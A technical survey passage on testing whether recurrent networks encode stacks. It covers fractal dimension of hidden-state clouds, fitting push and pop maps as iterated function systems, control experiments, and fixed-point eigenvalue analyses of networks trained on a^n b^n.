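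Sample size matters less for the low dimensions that a stack on a line produces than for higher ones. Ten thousand states can occupy at most 10,000 boxes, enough for at most 13 levels of the base-4 code, and the 50 million pairs among them can resolve more levels. Datseris and colleagues use a rule from Eckmann and Ruelle that N points can't give a correlation dimension above 2 log N / log(1/ρ), where ρ is the largest scale in the fit divided by the cloud's diameter. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is 6 for 1,000 points and 8 for 10,000, and an estimate close to the limit reflects the sample more than the network.

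The number of hidden units doesn't change the dimension of the code, and the estimates from pairs of points in the review were barely less accurate when the data had more coordinates. Noise is a bigger problem because it spreads in every direction of the state space. When Datseris and colleagues added 5% noise to a system with three coordinates and a dimension of about 1.9, most of the plot had a slope near 3. In a network with a hundred noisy units, the slope at small scales could be far steeper, and the noise would hide the deeper levels of the stack. Boxes also become awkward to use, because the diagonal of a box in a hundred dimensions is ten times its side.

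### Fractals in networks that have learned nothing

Even a clean slope over many levels may not come from training. In *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo and Hammer trace this problem to 1989, when Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland reported that hidden states form clusters before any training. Kolen examined the clusters in two 1994 papers, one on their origin and one on whether recurrent networks are state machines or iterated function systems. Tiňo and Hammer then worked out how large the fractal dimension of such clusters can be.

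Their network uses the usual update rule, with a matrix W that multiplies the previous state, an input vector for each symbol, and a nonlinear function g. W stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, α, and g stretches them by at most its steepest slope, which is 1/4 for the commonly used logistic function. Each symbol's map therefore has a contraction ratio of at most α/4, so all the maps shrink distances if α is below 4. Training usually starts from small weights, so a new network is normally a contracting IFS, in which every input, including a closing bracket, brings states closer together. The last few inputs then determine the state almost completely, which makes the network a suffix memory even before training.

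The bound follows from counting strings. Let a finite automaton generate the input, and let the number of strings of length n grow like e^(hn), where h is the entropy of the source. (It equals the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that counts the automaton's transitions.) The last n inputs confine the state to one of about e^(hn) pieces, and none is wider than a constant times r_max^n, where r_max is the largest contraction ratio among the symbols. Hence

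D ≤ h / log(1/r_max).

The dimension also has a lower bound, h / log(1/r_min), where r_min is the smallest factor by which any symbol's map can multiply a distance. This bound holds for the Hausdorff dimension of the limiting set, and therefore for the box-counting dimension, if different symbols send the states to regions that don't overlap. Tiňo and Hammer show that this condition holds if the symbols' input vectors move the units further apart than W can spread any two states. Sharper versions of both bounds use a separate ratio for each symbol, but they require solving an equation numerically.

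They tested the bounds on networks with five logistic units and a source that emits four symbols with equal probability, so h = log 4. They drew the recurrent weights at random between −w and w, for values of w from 0.05 to 0.35 in steps of 0.01. For each value they built 1,000 networks and averaged each bound across them. To save time, they approximated the contraction ratios and didn't check whether the regions overlapped. Either shortcut could have made the bounds too high.

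The estimates came from ten new networks at each of three values of w (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). Every network received the same sequence of 10,000 symbols, and its estimate was the box-counting dimension of the 10,000 resulting states. The mean estimates fell between the mean lower and upper bounds. The lower bound was never too high, despite the shortcuts.

At w = 0.12, the largest singular value of such a matrix is typically about a quarter, by a rough calculation, so the contraction ratio is at most about 1/16 and the upper bound on the dimension is log 4 / log 16 = 1/2. An untrained network with ordinary starting weights can therefore have a dimension similar to that of the base-4 stack. The formula does not depend on what the network has learned. Tiňo and Hammer say that their theory describes only the early stages of training. Trained networks that handle context-free languages often develop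 maps that stretch distances in some directions, as popping a stack requires.

### A suffix memory with the dimension of a stack

The same confusion can arise on the strings that are supposed to require a stack. If any bracket is open, a prefix of a two-bracket Dyck string can continue in three ways, with either opening bracket or with the one closing bracket that matches. If nothing is open, it can continue in two. This gives 2 prefixes of length 1, 6 of length 2, 16 of length 3 and 48 of length 4. As n grows, the number of prefixes of length n approaches half of 3^n.

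A suffix memory holds only the last n inputs, which can include closing brackets whose opening brackets came before that window. That raises the number of possible windows to roughly n × 3^n, but the extra factor of n does not change the dimension. If every input multiplies distances by r, the dimension is log 3 / log(1/r). For r = 1/9 it is log 3 / log 9 = 1/2, the same as for the base-4 stack.

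Such a memory is easy to build by assigning the digits 1, 3, 5 and 7 to the four brackets and having each input change the state from x to (x + digit)/9. The resulting states have gaps at every scale, so thresholds on x can identify the last input.

Even with a limit on depth, a suffix memory can have the same dimension as a stack, but at a different contraction ratio. If no more than five brackets are ever open, a finite automaton can generate the strings, as Tiňo and Hammer's theorem requires, and the number of strings of length n grows like 2.55^n. A suffix memory then has a dimension of 1/2 when its contraction ratio is about 0.15.

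Parfitt, Tiňo and Dorffner apply a suffix memory of this type in *Graded grammaticality in Prediction Fractal Machines*. They assign each symbol a corner of a cube with as many dimensions as needed, and each input moves the state halfway towards that symbol's corner, so strings that share a longer ending reach closer states. With four brackets at the corners of a square, the states reached by Dyck strings would have a dimension of log 3 / log 2, the same as Tabor's triangle for a stack with three symbols.

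One test used English texts converted to 17 tags for parts of speech and sentence starts. The method grouped the fractal's points into clusters and predicted the next tag from how often each tag had followed that cluster in training. With about 30 clusters, predictions from the fractal were correct for 37.1% of tags in grammatical text, compared with 36.8% for trained recurrent networks. With 200 clusters, the fractal's accuracy rose to 39.5%. So a fractal cloud that also supports good predictions isn't a sign of a stack.

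The dimension is more informative alongside the contraction ratio r, which one can measure by fitting the push maps. For the same r, a suffix memory's dimension on these strings is log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.58 times a stack's. At r = 1/4, the stack's dimension is 0.50 and the suffix memory's is 0.79. This comparison assumes the same ratio for all inputs and no overlap, so a trained network will follow it only approximately.

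### Controls

The obvious control is an untrained copy of the network, with the same starting weights, that reads the same strings. If its hidden states have the same dimension over the same range of scales, the trained network's fractal is not evidence of learning. A difference is only weak evidence, because training may just have made the weights larger and the contraction weaker. A second control, a copy of the trained network with its recurrent weights shuffled among the connections, helps separate the effect of the weights' size from the effect of their arrangement.

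Recent work on language models has used weaker baselines. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) compared hidden states from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to random vectors. Apart from repeated words, the first layer's states looked like the random vectors, while the last layer's had a correlation dimension far below the model's 1,536 coordinates. The value changed with the distance measure, and the paper treats it as an indicator of structure rather than a precise dimension. A lower dimension than that of random vectors is weak evidence of learned structure, because Tiňo and Hammer's untrained networks would have one too.

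A sharper test is to feed the trained network the same brackets in random order. All 4^n windows then become possible, and a suffix memory's dimension rises by a factor of log 4 / log 3, or 1.26, whatever its contraction ratio. With r = 1/9, it would rise from 0.50 to 0.63. A stack's dimension need not change by this factor, because wrong closing brackets push its state out of the code set.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, saw a large effect of this kind in the models' next-word log-probabilities, rather than in their hidden states. The dimension was about 6.5 for encyclopedia articles and typically above 10 for text with its words shuffled. When they limited how much preceding text the models could use, the dimension rose from about 3 with one word-piece of context to about 8 with 32, then fell back to about 6.5 with more.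 A longer memory can thus raise or lower the dimension, so one can't infer the length of a network's memory from it. Neither they nor Jaca and colleagues trained a network on nested strings, so their results aren't direct evidence about stacks.

The most useful controls restrict the cloud to states that follow the same recent inputs, chosen so that they cancel, such as `{}{}`. A stack returns to its earlier state after these four brackets, so the restricted cloud is as wide as the full one. In the suffix memory with r = 1/9, the brackets shrink the cloud to 1/6,561 of its full width. The experimenter has to compare widths rather than dimensions because a small piece of a fractal has the same dimension as the whole.

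The reverse restriction keeps only states that have the same stack but were reached through different strings. For example, the stack `({` remains after `({`, `(){}({`, and infinitely many longer strings. The base-4 code maps all these strings to one state, so the restricted cloud has dimension 0, whereas the suffix memory maps them to different states and the cloud keeps its dimension of 1/2.

A trained network may well store both a stack and a faint trace of recent inputs in the same units. The spread of states that share the same stack then limits how much of the stack one can read. In the base-4 code, two stacks that differ only in symbol n lie 2/4^n apart. If the trace spreads each state over a width of 0.01, it will blur the fourth symbol but not the third, unless the trace lies along a separate direction.

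Tracking probabilities can also produce fractal clouds. For example, suppose a source switches between two hidden conditions, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and after each symbol it changes condition with probability 0.4. An ideal predictor stores only the probability that the source is now in A and updates it by Bayes' rule, using one map for each symbol. This probability always lies between 0.57 and 0.59 after a 1, and between 0.41 and 0.43 after a 0. Earlier symbols split each range in the same way, which produces a Cantor set with dimension about 0.27.

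A network that learns to predict this source may therefore develop a fractal cloud even though the source has only two conditions and no stack. Bracket strings drawn by independent coin tosses avoid this problem because the brackets read so far determine the stack exactly and nothing else about the past affects the next symbol, so there is no hidden condition to infer. Strings from a source whose probabilities change along the way, for instance one that alternates between mostly opening and mostly closing brackets, can still cause the problem.

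## Fitting push and pop maps to the state updates

The fractal dimension depends only on where the hidden states lie, not on how the network moves between them. A stack, a queue and a suffix memory can all produce the same set of hidden states, but they update the state differently at each bracket. An experimenter can measure these updates by recording the state before and after each bracket and fitting a map to the pairs.

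### Recovering maps from a set of points

Mathematicians faced a harder version of this task in the 1980s, when they hoped to compress images by storing each one as an iterated function system (IFS). The attractor of an IFS is the set that its maps together send onto itself, as the two pushes of the base-4 code do with the Cantor set. The University of Waterloo's *Iterated function systems (IFS) and the construction of fractal sets* defines the inverse problem as finding maps whose attractor approximates a given set S. The strategy is to cover S as closely as possible with shrunken copies of itself, and it goes back to *Solution of an inverse problem for fractals and other sets* (Barnsley, Ervin and colleagues, 1986).

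The collage theorem shows why this works. Let W(S) be the union of the copies, A the attractor, and s the largest contraction ratio among the maps, with s below 1. Let the Hausdorff distance d between two sets be the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. Then

if d(S, W(S)) ≤ ε, then d(S, A) ≤ ε/(1 − s).

Since A = W(A), the triangle inequality gives d(S, A) ≤ d(S, W(S)) + d(W(S), W(A)). Applying W to two sets multiplies the distance between them by at most s, a property that *Structural characterization of chaos game fractals using small-angle scattering analysis* also uses. So d(S, A) ≤ ε + s·d(S, A), and rearranging gives the bound. For the base-4 pushes, s is 1/4 and the attractor is within 1.33ε of S. For maps with s = 0.95, the bound is 20ε, which may be too loose to be useful.

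The theorem gives a way to judge a set of maps but not a way to find one. Mantica and Sloan's *Chaotic Optimization and the Construction of Fractals* treats the problem as a search for the parameters that reconstruct a given fractal. The Waterloo notes call the general problem very difficult, especially to automate, because nobody knows in advance which part of S each map should produce or where it should send each point.

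Each step of a recurrent network's run supplies a state, the symbol the network read, and the next state. These records can distinguish between maps that the cloud of states alone cannot. The base-4 Cantor set is symmetric about 2/3, so the maps z/4 + 1/4 and 7/12 − z/4 both send it onto its lower half. The first map sends 0.75 to 0.4375 and the second sends it to 0.3958, so a single recorded push of { from that state is enough to choose between them.

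Known symbols also give a stronger version of the collage bound. If each fitted push is wrong by at most ε, and the fitted maps multiply distances by at most s < 1, then the state they predict for any stack is within ε/(1 − s) of the network's state, however deep the stack. Each new push adds an error of up to ε but shrinks the errors from earlier pushes. Pops have no such guarantee because they magnify errors.

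### Fitting one map per symbol

The network's weights already give every map exactly, but as a nonlinear function of perhaps a hundred units. Fitting tests whether a much simpler function describes the map's effect on the states that occur.

The experimenter first projects the states onto the few directions in which they vary most. For each symbol s, least squares then finds the matrix A_s and the offset b_s that minimise the sum of

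‖h_t − A_s h_{t−1} − b_s‖²

over all steps at which the network read s. A map of this form is affine. In the plane it has six unknown numbers, so three pairs of points determine it, and in p dimensions it has p(p + 1) unknowns and needs p + 1 pairs. Real fits should use far more.

The singular values of A_s are the factors by which the map stretches or shrinks distances in different directions. Only directions in which the states differ matter, so it helps to compare these factors with how much the symbol changes the distances between pairs of recorded states. For the base-4 code, the fit gives a ratio of 1/4 for both opening brackets, with offsets of 1/4 and 3/4, and a ratio of 4 for the closing brackets.

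The final check should use states from deeper stacks than the fit did, for example depths 5 to 8 after a fit on depths up to 4. Splitting the steps at random would make the check too easy, because a stack keeps returning to the same shallow states and many of them would appear in both halves.

A map can explain most of the variance and still fit poorly. In the base-4 code, with both symbols equally common, each level of the stack contributes only 1/16 as much variance as the level above it. A map that reproduced the top two symbols of the next state and lost everything below them would still explain 99.6% of the variance. A better measure is how many stack levels the error leaves readable. For n symbols to remain readable, the error has to stay below 1/(2 × 4^n), half the width of the gap at that level. The projection should not be chosen by explained variance alone either, because directions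 with little variance may hold the deeper symbols.

Scatter in the measured states also lowers the fitted slope of a pop. If the projection adds random scatter of 0.02 to each state, unrelated to where the state goes next, the usual formula for regression with a noisy input gives a base-4 pop a slope of about 3.65 instead of 4, while the push slope barely changes. The product of the two slopes is then about 0.91 instead of 1, even though the pop undoes the push exactly. The experimenter can avoid this by moving the network's full state a little way toward another recorded state, running the network for one step, and measuring how far the result moves.

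### What a successful fit looks like

Tabor's hand-built network on the Sierpinski triangle is a good model for such a fit. The simplest sentence in its language is abcd, and another complete sentence may follow any of the letters, as in abcaabcdbcdd. The network must store its position in each unfinished sentence, so its stack has three symbols, A, B and C. The state is a point (x, y) that starts at (1/2, 1/2).

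| Letter | What it does to the state | Ratio | Effect on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | halves x and y, then adds 1/2 to x | 1/2 | pushes A |
| b | subtracts 1/2 from x | 1 | replaces the top A with B |
| c | adds 1/2 to y | 1 | replaces the top B with C |
| d | subtracts 1/2 from y, then doubles x and y | 2 | pops C |

After abca the state is (5/8, 3/8). An embedded abcd then takes it through (13/16, 3/16), (5/16, 3/16) and (5/16, 11/16), and back to (5/8, 3/8). The four ratios multiply to 1, which is necessary for a complete sentence to leave the stack unchanged.

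The ratios for b and c make sense only if these letters change the top symbol, so they would puzzle an experimenter who expected every letter to push or pop. Tabor's network also reads the top of the stack easily, because each symbol has its own corner of the triangle and a threshold of 1/2 on each coordinate separates the corners.

### Curved maps and maps in pieces

In a trained network, the contraction ratio often varies across the state space. A tanh unit's slope is steepest near zero and almost flat near the unit's limits, so the weights alone don't determine the ratio. In *Neuro-Fractal Composition of Meaning*, Levy (2004) generated a galaxy-shaped fractal from two maps whose linear parts didn't contract. This worked because he passed their output through a logistic function.

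A curved map can still be an exact stack operation. Suppose a network stores the square of the base-4 number. Its pops still undo its pushes exactly, but the ratio for pushing ( falls from 0.625 at the lowest state of the limiting set to 0.25 at the highest. A straight-line fit would leave an error at every depth and make an exact code look approximate. Fitting each small group of neighbouring states separately would show that the ratio changes smoothly. In a ReLU network, the map is affine wherever the same set of units is active, so the pieces have exact boundaries and the experimenter can fit each one separately.

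Fitting a single line can also miss the stretching altogether. *Fractal grammars which recover from perturbations* (Tabor, 2015) describes a network for a^n b^n that corrects its state after a disturbance. The state starts at 0, and each a sends x to x/2 + 1. Each b sends x to 2x + 2 if x is below −1, to 0 if x is between −1 and 1, and to −2x + 2 if x is 1 or more. In the string aaabbb, the a's move the state to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the b's move it to −1.5, −1 and 0. Both outer pieces of the b map double distances. But a single least-squares line through all the b steps in the strings with n from 1 to 4 has a slope of about −0.15, which would wrongly suggest that b almost erases the state.

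Adding pieces always reduces the error, so the number of pieces must stay fixed as the depth grows. If each new depth requires its own map, the fit is only a list of the states the network visited. In an extreme case, Levy represented a phrase as a tree of word vectors and solved linear equations to find a separate pair of maps for every branching point. The maps reproduce the tree exactly, but he objects that they are a collection of arbitrary coefficients with none of the regularity of a grammar.

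### An IFS is not necessarily a stack

Even knowing the maps exactly may not settle the question. In *Infinite RAAM*, Levy, Melnik and Pollack (2000) studied recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a network that Pollack introduced in 1990 to store a tree in a short list of numbers. An encoder merges two branches into one code, and a decoder repeatedly splits codes in two until it reaches the words at the ends of the branches.

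Levy and colleagues' decoder has four units and 12 weights. It turns a point in a square into two new points, one for the left branch and one for the right, so it is an iterated function system (IFS) with two maps. In earlier versions, decoding stopped when all values were close to 0 or 1, which sometimes happened too early or never. Levy and colleagues stop when a point reaches the attractor. They also build the encoder as the mathematical inverse of the decoder instead of training it, so the two are as closely matched as push and pop. However, decoding a tree draws points together and encoding one spreads them out, the reverse of what pop and push do in a stack.

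They then searched for weights by making random changes and keeping improvements, using 14 example strings from each of two languages: a^n b^n and strings followed by their own reversal. For each language, the average network covered six strings and the best covered ten. But 74% of the strings generated by the best a^n b^n network fitted the pattern, compared with 14% for the best mirror network, which Levy and colleagues describe as essentially guessing. Both networks were IFSs with fractal attractors, but only the one with the counting task learned much of its rule. These are small experiments from 2000 with a crude search method, so they are weak evidence of what gradient descent could find.

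*Fractals in the Nervous System* (2009) cites later work by Levy and Pollack as support for Kolen's view that a recurrent network's dynamics are an iterated function system (IFS). Levy and Pollack found that every point in the hidden layer either lies on the attractor or reaches it in finitely many steps. At any finite resolution, this is true of every contracting IFS, including a suffix memory, so the finding can't show that a network stores a stack.

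*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) applies IFS ideas to language models. It fits a map by minimising the difference between the states observed at one layer and the states predicted by iterating the map from the prompt's initial states. The iterations run from layer to layer, not from symbol to symbol, so none corresponds to a push or a pop.

### Four tests that matter more than fit error

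The suffix memory from the previous section updates its state to (x + digit)/9, with the digits 1, 3, 5 and 7 for {, (, } and ). Affine maps fit these updates with no error at any depth, so a good fit isn't enough to identify a stack. The table compares the suffix memory with the base-4 stack on four tests of what the maps do.

| Test | Base-4 stack | Suffix memory |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip: start after `({`, then read `()` | 0.438 → 0.859 → 0.438 | 0.148 → 0.350 → 0.817 |
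| Same stack: `({`, `()({` and `({{}` | 0.438 each time | 0.148, 0.158 and 0.570 |
| Different top symbols: `({}` and `{{}` | 0.750 and 0.250 | 0.572 and 0.569 |
| Inserted state for an unseen stack such as `({{({` | every symbol pops correctly | only the first closing bracket is easy to read |

The round-trip test pushes a symbol, pops it, and measures how far the state ends up from where it began. The suffix memory ends between 0.814 and 0.826 after `()`, whatever came before, so it generally doesn't return to its starting state. A single round trip can miss a small mismatch between push and pop, so the test should also push ten symbols and pop all ten. If each pop stretches 0.7% too much, one round trip is off by 0.7% and ten nested ones by about 7%. Korsky and Berwick's network keeps its stack in one unit after a push and in another after a pop. A network like this would fail if the test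 started just after a push, so the test should start just after a pop.

The same-stack test must use strings that leave the same stack but end differently. The suffix memory almost passes on `({` and `()({`, because both end in the same two brackets, but clearly fails on `({{}`. The spread among states with the same stack should be much smaller than the distance between states with different stacks. If it isn't, the experimenter can run the network from each state on the same continuations and compare the outputs to check whether the states are functionally equivalent.

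The third test measures the gap between the regions for different top symbols. In the base-4 code, the gap never falls below 1/4. In the suffix memory, two histories that differ only in the bracket now on top are 0.003 apart after one closed pair, and each further pair divides that distance by 81. The experimenter should therefore increase the number of closed pairs as well as the stack depth, and plot the smallest gap against both.

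The first three tests use states that the network reached by itself. The inserted-state test checks whether the network uses the fitted code. The experimenter chooses a stack that was not in the fit, computes its state from the fitted pushes, sets the hidden units to that state, and feeds the network closing brackets. For `({{({` in the base-4 code, the computed state is 471/1,024, or about 0.460. The correct closing brackets take it through 0.840, 0.359, 0.438 and 0.750 to 0, and a threshold at 5/8, halfway across the gap, identifies every symbol. If the fit used a projection, the computed state lacks values for the discarded directions. Setting these to their averages is a reasonable start, though some networks may depend on those directions.

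This test is very sensitive to the fit. If the fitted push slope is 0.249 instead of 0.25 and the offsets are right, the computed state is wrong by just under 0.001, which is within the collage bound of about 0.0013. Each pop multiplies the error by 4. The first four symbols still come out correctly, but by the fifth the state is 0.502 instead of 0.750, and the network reads { where it should read (. To tell such an error in the fit from a faulty stack, the experimenter should also insert a state that the network itself reached with the same stack. If the network pops that state correctly, the fit needs more precision.

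A bounded-depth stack with slots can pass all four tests up to its limit, even on unseen stacks, because copying symbols from slot to slot is an affine map. The fitted push matrix may reveal the limit. With three slots, the matrix moves the first slot's contents to the second and the second's to the third, and discards the third's, so its cube is zero. In the base-4 code, three pushes multiply differences by 1/64, which is small but not zero. Distinguishing the two requires matrix entries accurate to well within 1/64, and a stack with more slots requires a much more accurate fit.

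### Why a pop has to stretch

Suppose a push brings two states from 0.4 apart to 0.1 apart. A pop that undoes the push must move them back to 0.4 apart, stretching the distance by a factor of 4. In general, if a push multiplies the distance between two states by r, the pop that undoes it must multiply that distance by 1/r. This holds for each pair of states even when the maps are curved. Wiles and colleagues describe the same balance between shrinking and stretching in a trained counting network.

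Now consider a layer in which no input ever increases the distance between two states. Its pushes can't shrink distances either, because no pop could restore them. Let g be the gap between the regions for different top symbols. Two stacks of equal depth that share their top four symbols and differ in the fifth had states at least g apart when the fifth was on top, and the four later pushes left that distance unchanged. So all k^n stacks of depth n, for k types of bracket, are at least g apart. A ball of radius R in d dimensions has room for at most (1 + 2R/g)^d such points, which means that

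n ≤ d log(1 + 2R/g) / log k.

With 16 units, a radius of 1, a gap of 1/4 and two types of bracket, the stack can be at most 50 deep. This limit grows with the number of units, as in a slot code, but not with numerical precision, so such a layer can't hold a digit-shift code.

Several recurrent layers in recent language models never move two states apart when both receive the same input. Mamba (2023) multiplies each entry of its state by a number between 0 and 1 and then adds a new term. It computes both the number and the term from the layer's input, not from the state, so the distance between two states cannot grow. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba used in its Qwen3-Next models of 2025, removes part of the state along one direction and scales down the rest, and neither operation increases distances. A single layer of either kind can be a suffix memory but not an analog stack for two symbols.

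The argument can fail for an LSTM, even though its forget gate is also between 0 and 1, because the gate depends on the previous state. For example, a simplified unit might replace its value c with c times σ(20c − 10), where σ is here the logistic function. At c = 0.5 the gate is 0.5, but a small change in c also changes the gate, so the result changes three times as much as c did. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the slope of the whole update and can't infer it from the gate's value.

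Several non-stretching layers together can stretch a difference more than one layer can. A small difference in the first layer can cause a larger one in the second, up to some factor M at each step. The first layer's difference never grows, so after n steps the second layer's has grown by at most nM times the first layer's difference. With M = 10 and 20 pops, that allows a total stretch of about 200, whereas the base-4 code needs 4^20, or about a trillion. With L layers, the possible stretch grows roughly like n^(L−1), which is eventually slower than 4^n. But for twelve layers with the same M, the bound at 20 pops is far above a trillion, so the argument doesn't rule out a stack 20 symbols deep in such a model.

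The readout can also do some of the stretching. A suffix memory with unlimited precision keeps the whole input, so a complicated enough readout could compute the current stack from it at every step without the layer ever popping anything. Double precision holds only about 16 inputs at a ratio of 1/9, so this method fails on long shallow strings as well as on deep ones. For a model with several layers, the experimenter should fit the maps to the states of all the layers together, since the layers may jointly stretch distances during a pop even if no single layer does.

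## Fixed points in networks trained on one-symbol stacks

The trained networks that researchers understand best have two hidden units and learned a^n b^n or one-bracket Dyck. In such a network, one can check the balance between push and pop without fitting maps to thousands of recorded states, because most of the information is in how each letter's map behaves near a single point.

### Fixed points and eigenvalues

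A fixed point of a map F is a state h* that the map leaves unchanged, so F(h*) = h*. If the state starts at the fixed point of F_a, it stays there however many a's the network reads. Close to the point, a linear map approximates F:

F(h) − h* ≈ J(h − h*).

The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each unit's new value changes with each unit's old value. It multiplies a displacement along one of its eigenvectors by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. After n repetitions of the letter, the displacement is λ^n times its original size.

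The fixed point attracts the state along an eigenvector if its eigenvalue λ is between −1 and 1, and repels it if λ is outside that range. A saddle point attracts along one direction and repels along another. If λ is negative, the state jumps to the other side of the point at every step. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state circle the point.

The base-4 stack already works this way when it has only one symbol. The maps for pushing and popping 0 share a fixed point at 1/3, where their eigenvalues are 1/4 and 4 respectively, so the distance from 1/3 stores the height of the stack.

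In a network with nonlinear units, the eigenvalue at a fixed point only approximates how much each step scales the distance to that point, and the approximation improves as the state gets closer. For example, a logistic unit that sends its value h to 1/(1 + e^(2.8h − 1.4)) has a fixed point at 0.5, where its slope, and so its eigenvalue, is −0.7. Starting from 0.9, the unit goes to 0.246, 0.671, 0.383 and 0.581. Its distance from 0.5 shrinks by factors of 0.63, 0.67, 0.69 and 0.69, approaching 0.7. Doubling the weight and the bias changes the slope to −1.4, and values near 0.5 then swing away from it.

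### Winding up and unwinding

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 simple recurrent networks to predict the next letter in strings a^n b^n with n up to 11. A network can't predict when the a's will end, but after the first b, the remaining b's and the a that starts the next string are all determined.

Both hidden units oscillate, though Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose value rose steadily with the number of a's. While the network reads a's, one unit swings around an attracting fixed point in smaller and smaller steps, and the other hardly moves. The first b reverses their roles. The second unit starts close to a repelling point and swings in larger and larger steps until the state crosses the line where the output changes from b to a. More a's leave the state closer to the attracting point, so the second unit starts closer to the repelling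 one and takes more b's to escape. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

After two million letters of training, four networks had reached n = 12 and one n = 18 (the paper's discussion gives 21). After three million, none got past 11. Adjusting the recurrent weights slightly by hand extended the best network to n = 85, so the mechanism could handle much larger n than training had reached.

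### Matched rates and alignment

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, identified two conditions for this mechanism to count correctly. Let λ_a and λ_b be the eigenvalues largest in absolute value at the attracting point of F_a and the saddle point of F_b, respectively. The smaller eigenvalues matter less because displacements in their directions die out first.

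The rates match if λ_a λ_b = 1, so that each b undoes the shrinking of one a.

The alignment condition concerns the switch from a's to b's. After n a's, the state is at the attracting point of F_a plus a displacement proportional to λ_a^n. The first b contracts the state along the saddle's attracting direction, leaving almost only its displacement along the repelling direction. If the attracting point of F_a lies on the line through the saddle in its attracting direction, the remaining displacement is proportional to λ_a^n, as processing the b's requires. If the point is a distance δ off this line, the b's start with an extra displacement δ for every n. Once λ_a^n is much smaller than δ, the network can't distinguish long strings from one another.

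Both conditions already appear in *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), which compares four networks:

| Behaviour | Largest n | λ_a | λ_b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady movement | 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| Steady movement | 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| Oscillation | 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| Oscillation | 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

The network that reached 8 had no repelling point, so the comparison uses the point where its state moved least. Four networks are a small sample, but the gap between the products is wide. The two poorly matched networks still counted to 7 and 8, so correct answers on short strings are weak evidence that a network has the balanced mechanism.

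### Twelve hundred networks

Bodén and Blair collected a much larger sample, using a second-order network designed by Pollack. It multiplies the state by the input, which gives each letter its own recurrent weights. In Wiles and Elman's networks, the two letters share those weights and differ only in what they add. Bodén and Blair trained 1,200 networks with two state units on up to 10,000 strings each, with n from 1 to 10. They counted a network as successful if it handled all ten lengths at any time during training. About 150 succeeded, and the best training settings produced 40 successes in 200 networks.

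About 80% of the successful networks oscillated, and about 15% followed a new pattern in which the state spirals in towards a fixed point on a's and spirals out in the opposite direction on b's. The remaining 5% or so moved steadily in one direction and generalised poorly, so Bodén and Blair left them out of the analysis.

| | Oscillating | Spiralling |
|---|---|---|
| Networks analysed | 60 | 20 |
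| Mean λ_a | −0.68 (SD 0.07) | 0.48 ± 0.83i |
| Mean λ_b | −1.42 (SD 0.10) | 0.61 ± 1.08i |
| Mean sizes, ignoring sign and rotation | 0.68 and 1.42 | 0.97 and 1.27 |
| Product of sizes | 0.96 (SD 0.07) | 1.23, from the two means |
| Mean largest n | 18.9 (SD 5.9) | 12.6 (SD 3.0) |
| Best network's largest n | 29 | 19 |

The last two rows somewhat overstate how well the networks generalise. Bodén and Blair trained each successful network on up to 10,000 more strings at a low learning rate, tested it throughout, and recorded its best result, so the figure of 18.9 is an average of these best results. The eigenvalues seem to come from the weights before this extra training, so they may not describe quite the same networks as the generalisation results.

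### What a product of 0.96 implies

If the two rates multiplied to exactly 1, n a's and n b's would return the state to the same distance from the saddle for every n. Their product is 0.96, so the distance is off by a factor of 0.96^n, which is about 0.66 at n = 10 and 0.46 at n = 19. One b multiplies the distance by 1.42, so the error at n = 10 is larger than the effect of one b. One might therefore expect the network to miscount before n = 10.

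Oscillation gives it a larger margin. The state is on one side of the saddle after the last b and on the other side after the b before it, so the output line can separate those two easily. The danger is confusing the last b with the one two places earlier, when the state was on the same side. Those two distances differ by a factor of 1.42², or about 2. If the line is in the best possible place, the network counts correctly from 1 to N as long as

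N − 1 < 2 log|λ_b| / |log(λ_a λ_b)|.

For the mean eigenvalues the right-hand side is 17.2, so N is 18. This is close to the observed mean of 18.9, but some of the agreement must be luck. The same formula predicts that a network one standard deviation below the mean, with a product of 0.89, should fail after n = 7, yet every successful network had reached 10. The curvature of the maps away from their fixed points presumably makes up for some of the mismatch. The formula puts the two oscillating networks in the 1995 comparison in the right order but overestimates both, giving 24 and 40 when they reached 16 and 25.

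Misalignment could explain the overestimates. Bodén and Blair report an average misalignment of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.00, and take the condition as confirmed. But after 18 a's at a rate of 0.68, the state's distance from the fixed point has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original value. An error of 0.004 would round to 0.00 and yet be larger than that remaining distance. Anyone repeating the test should report the misalignment to more decimal places and compare it with |λ_a|^n at the depth where the network fails.

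The eigenvalue test works less well for the spiralling networks. A product of 1.23 implies an error of a factor of 8 by n = 10, yet all these networks counted to 10. This is probably because their states never get close to the fixed point. At a rate of 0.97, ten a's would bring the state only about a quarter of the way in, and the eigenvalue doesn't describe the motion that far out. For these networks, Bodén and Blair require the two fixed points to be close together and the b's to turn the state back by the same angle as the a's turned it forward, instead of requiring matched eigenvalue sizes. The fixed points were close, at 0.05 apart on average. The mean eigenvalues correspond to a turn of about 60 degrees per letter, and the average mismatch was 0.03 radians, which adds up to about 22 degrees by n = 12.6. The outward spiral also eventually joins a closed curve around the repelling point,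 which strictly limits the number of pops.

So a product far from 1 doesn't prove that a network lacks a balanced push and pop, and checking the distances between recorded states is still necessary.

### When a's can follow b's

One-bracket Dyck is a harder test because the network may have to start pushing again before it has finished popping. An oscillating network keeps the count in one part of the state space while reading a's and in another while reading b's, so the count must also move back when pushing resumes. This adds a mirror-image alignment condition: the fixed point of F_b must lie on the line through the fixed point of F_a along the direction in which F_a contracts fastest. The network in the 1995 report that had reached n = 16 handled `aabaabbb` correctly without training on such strings.

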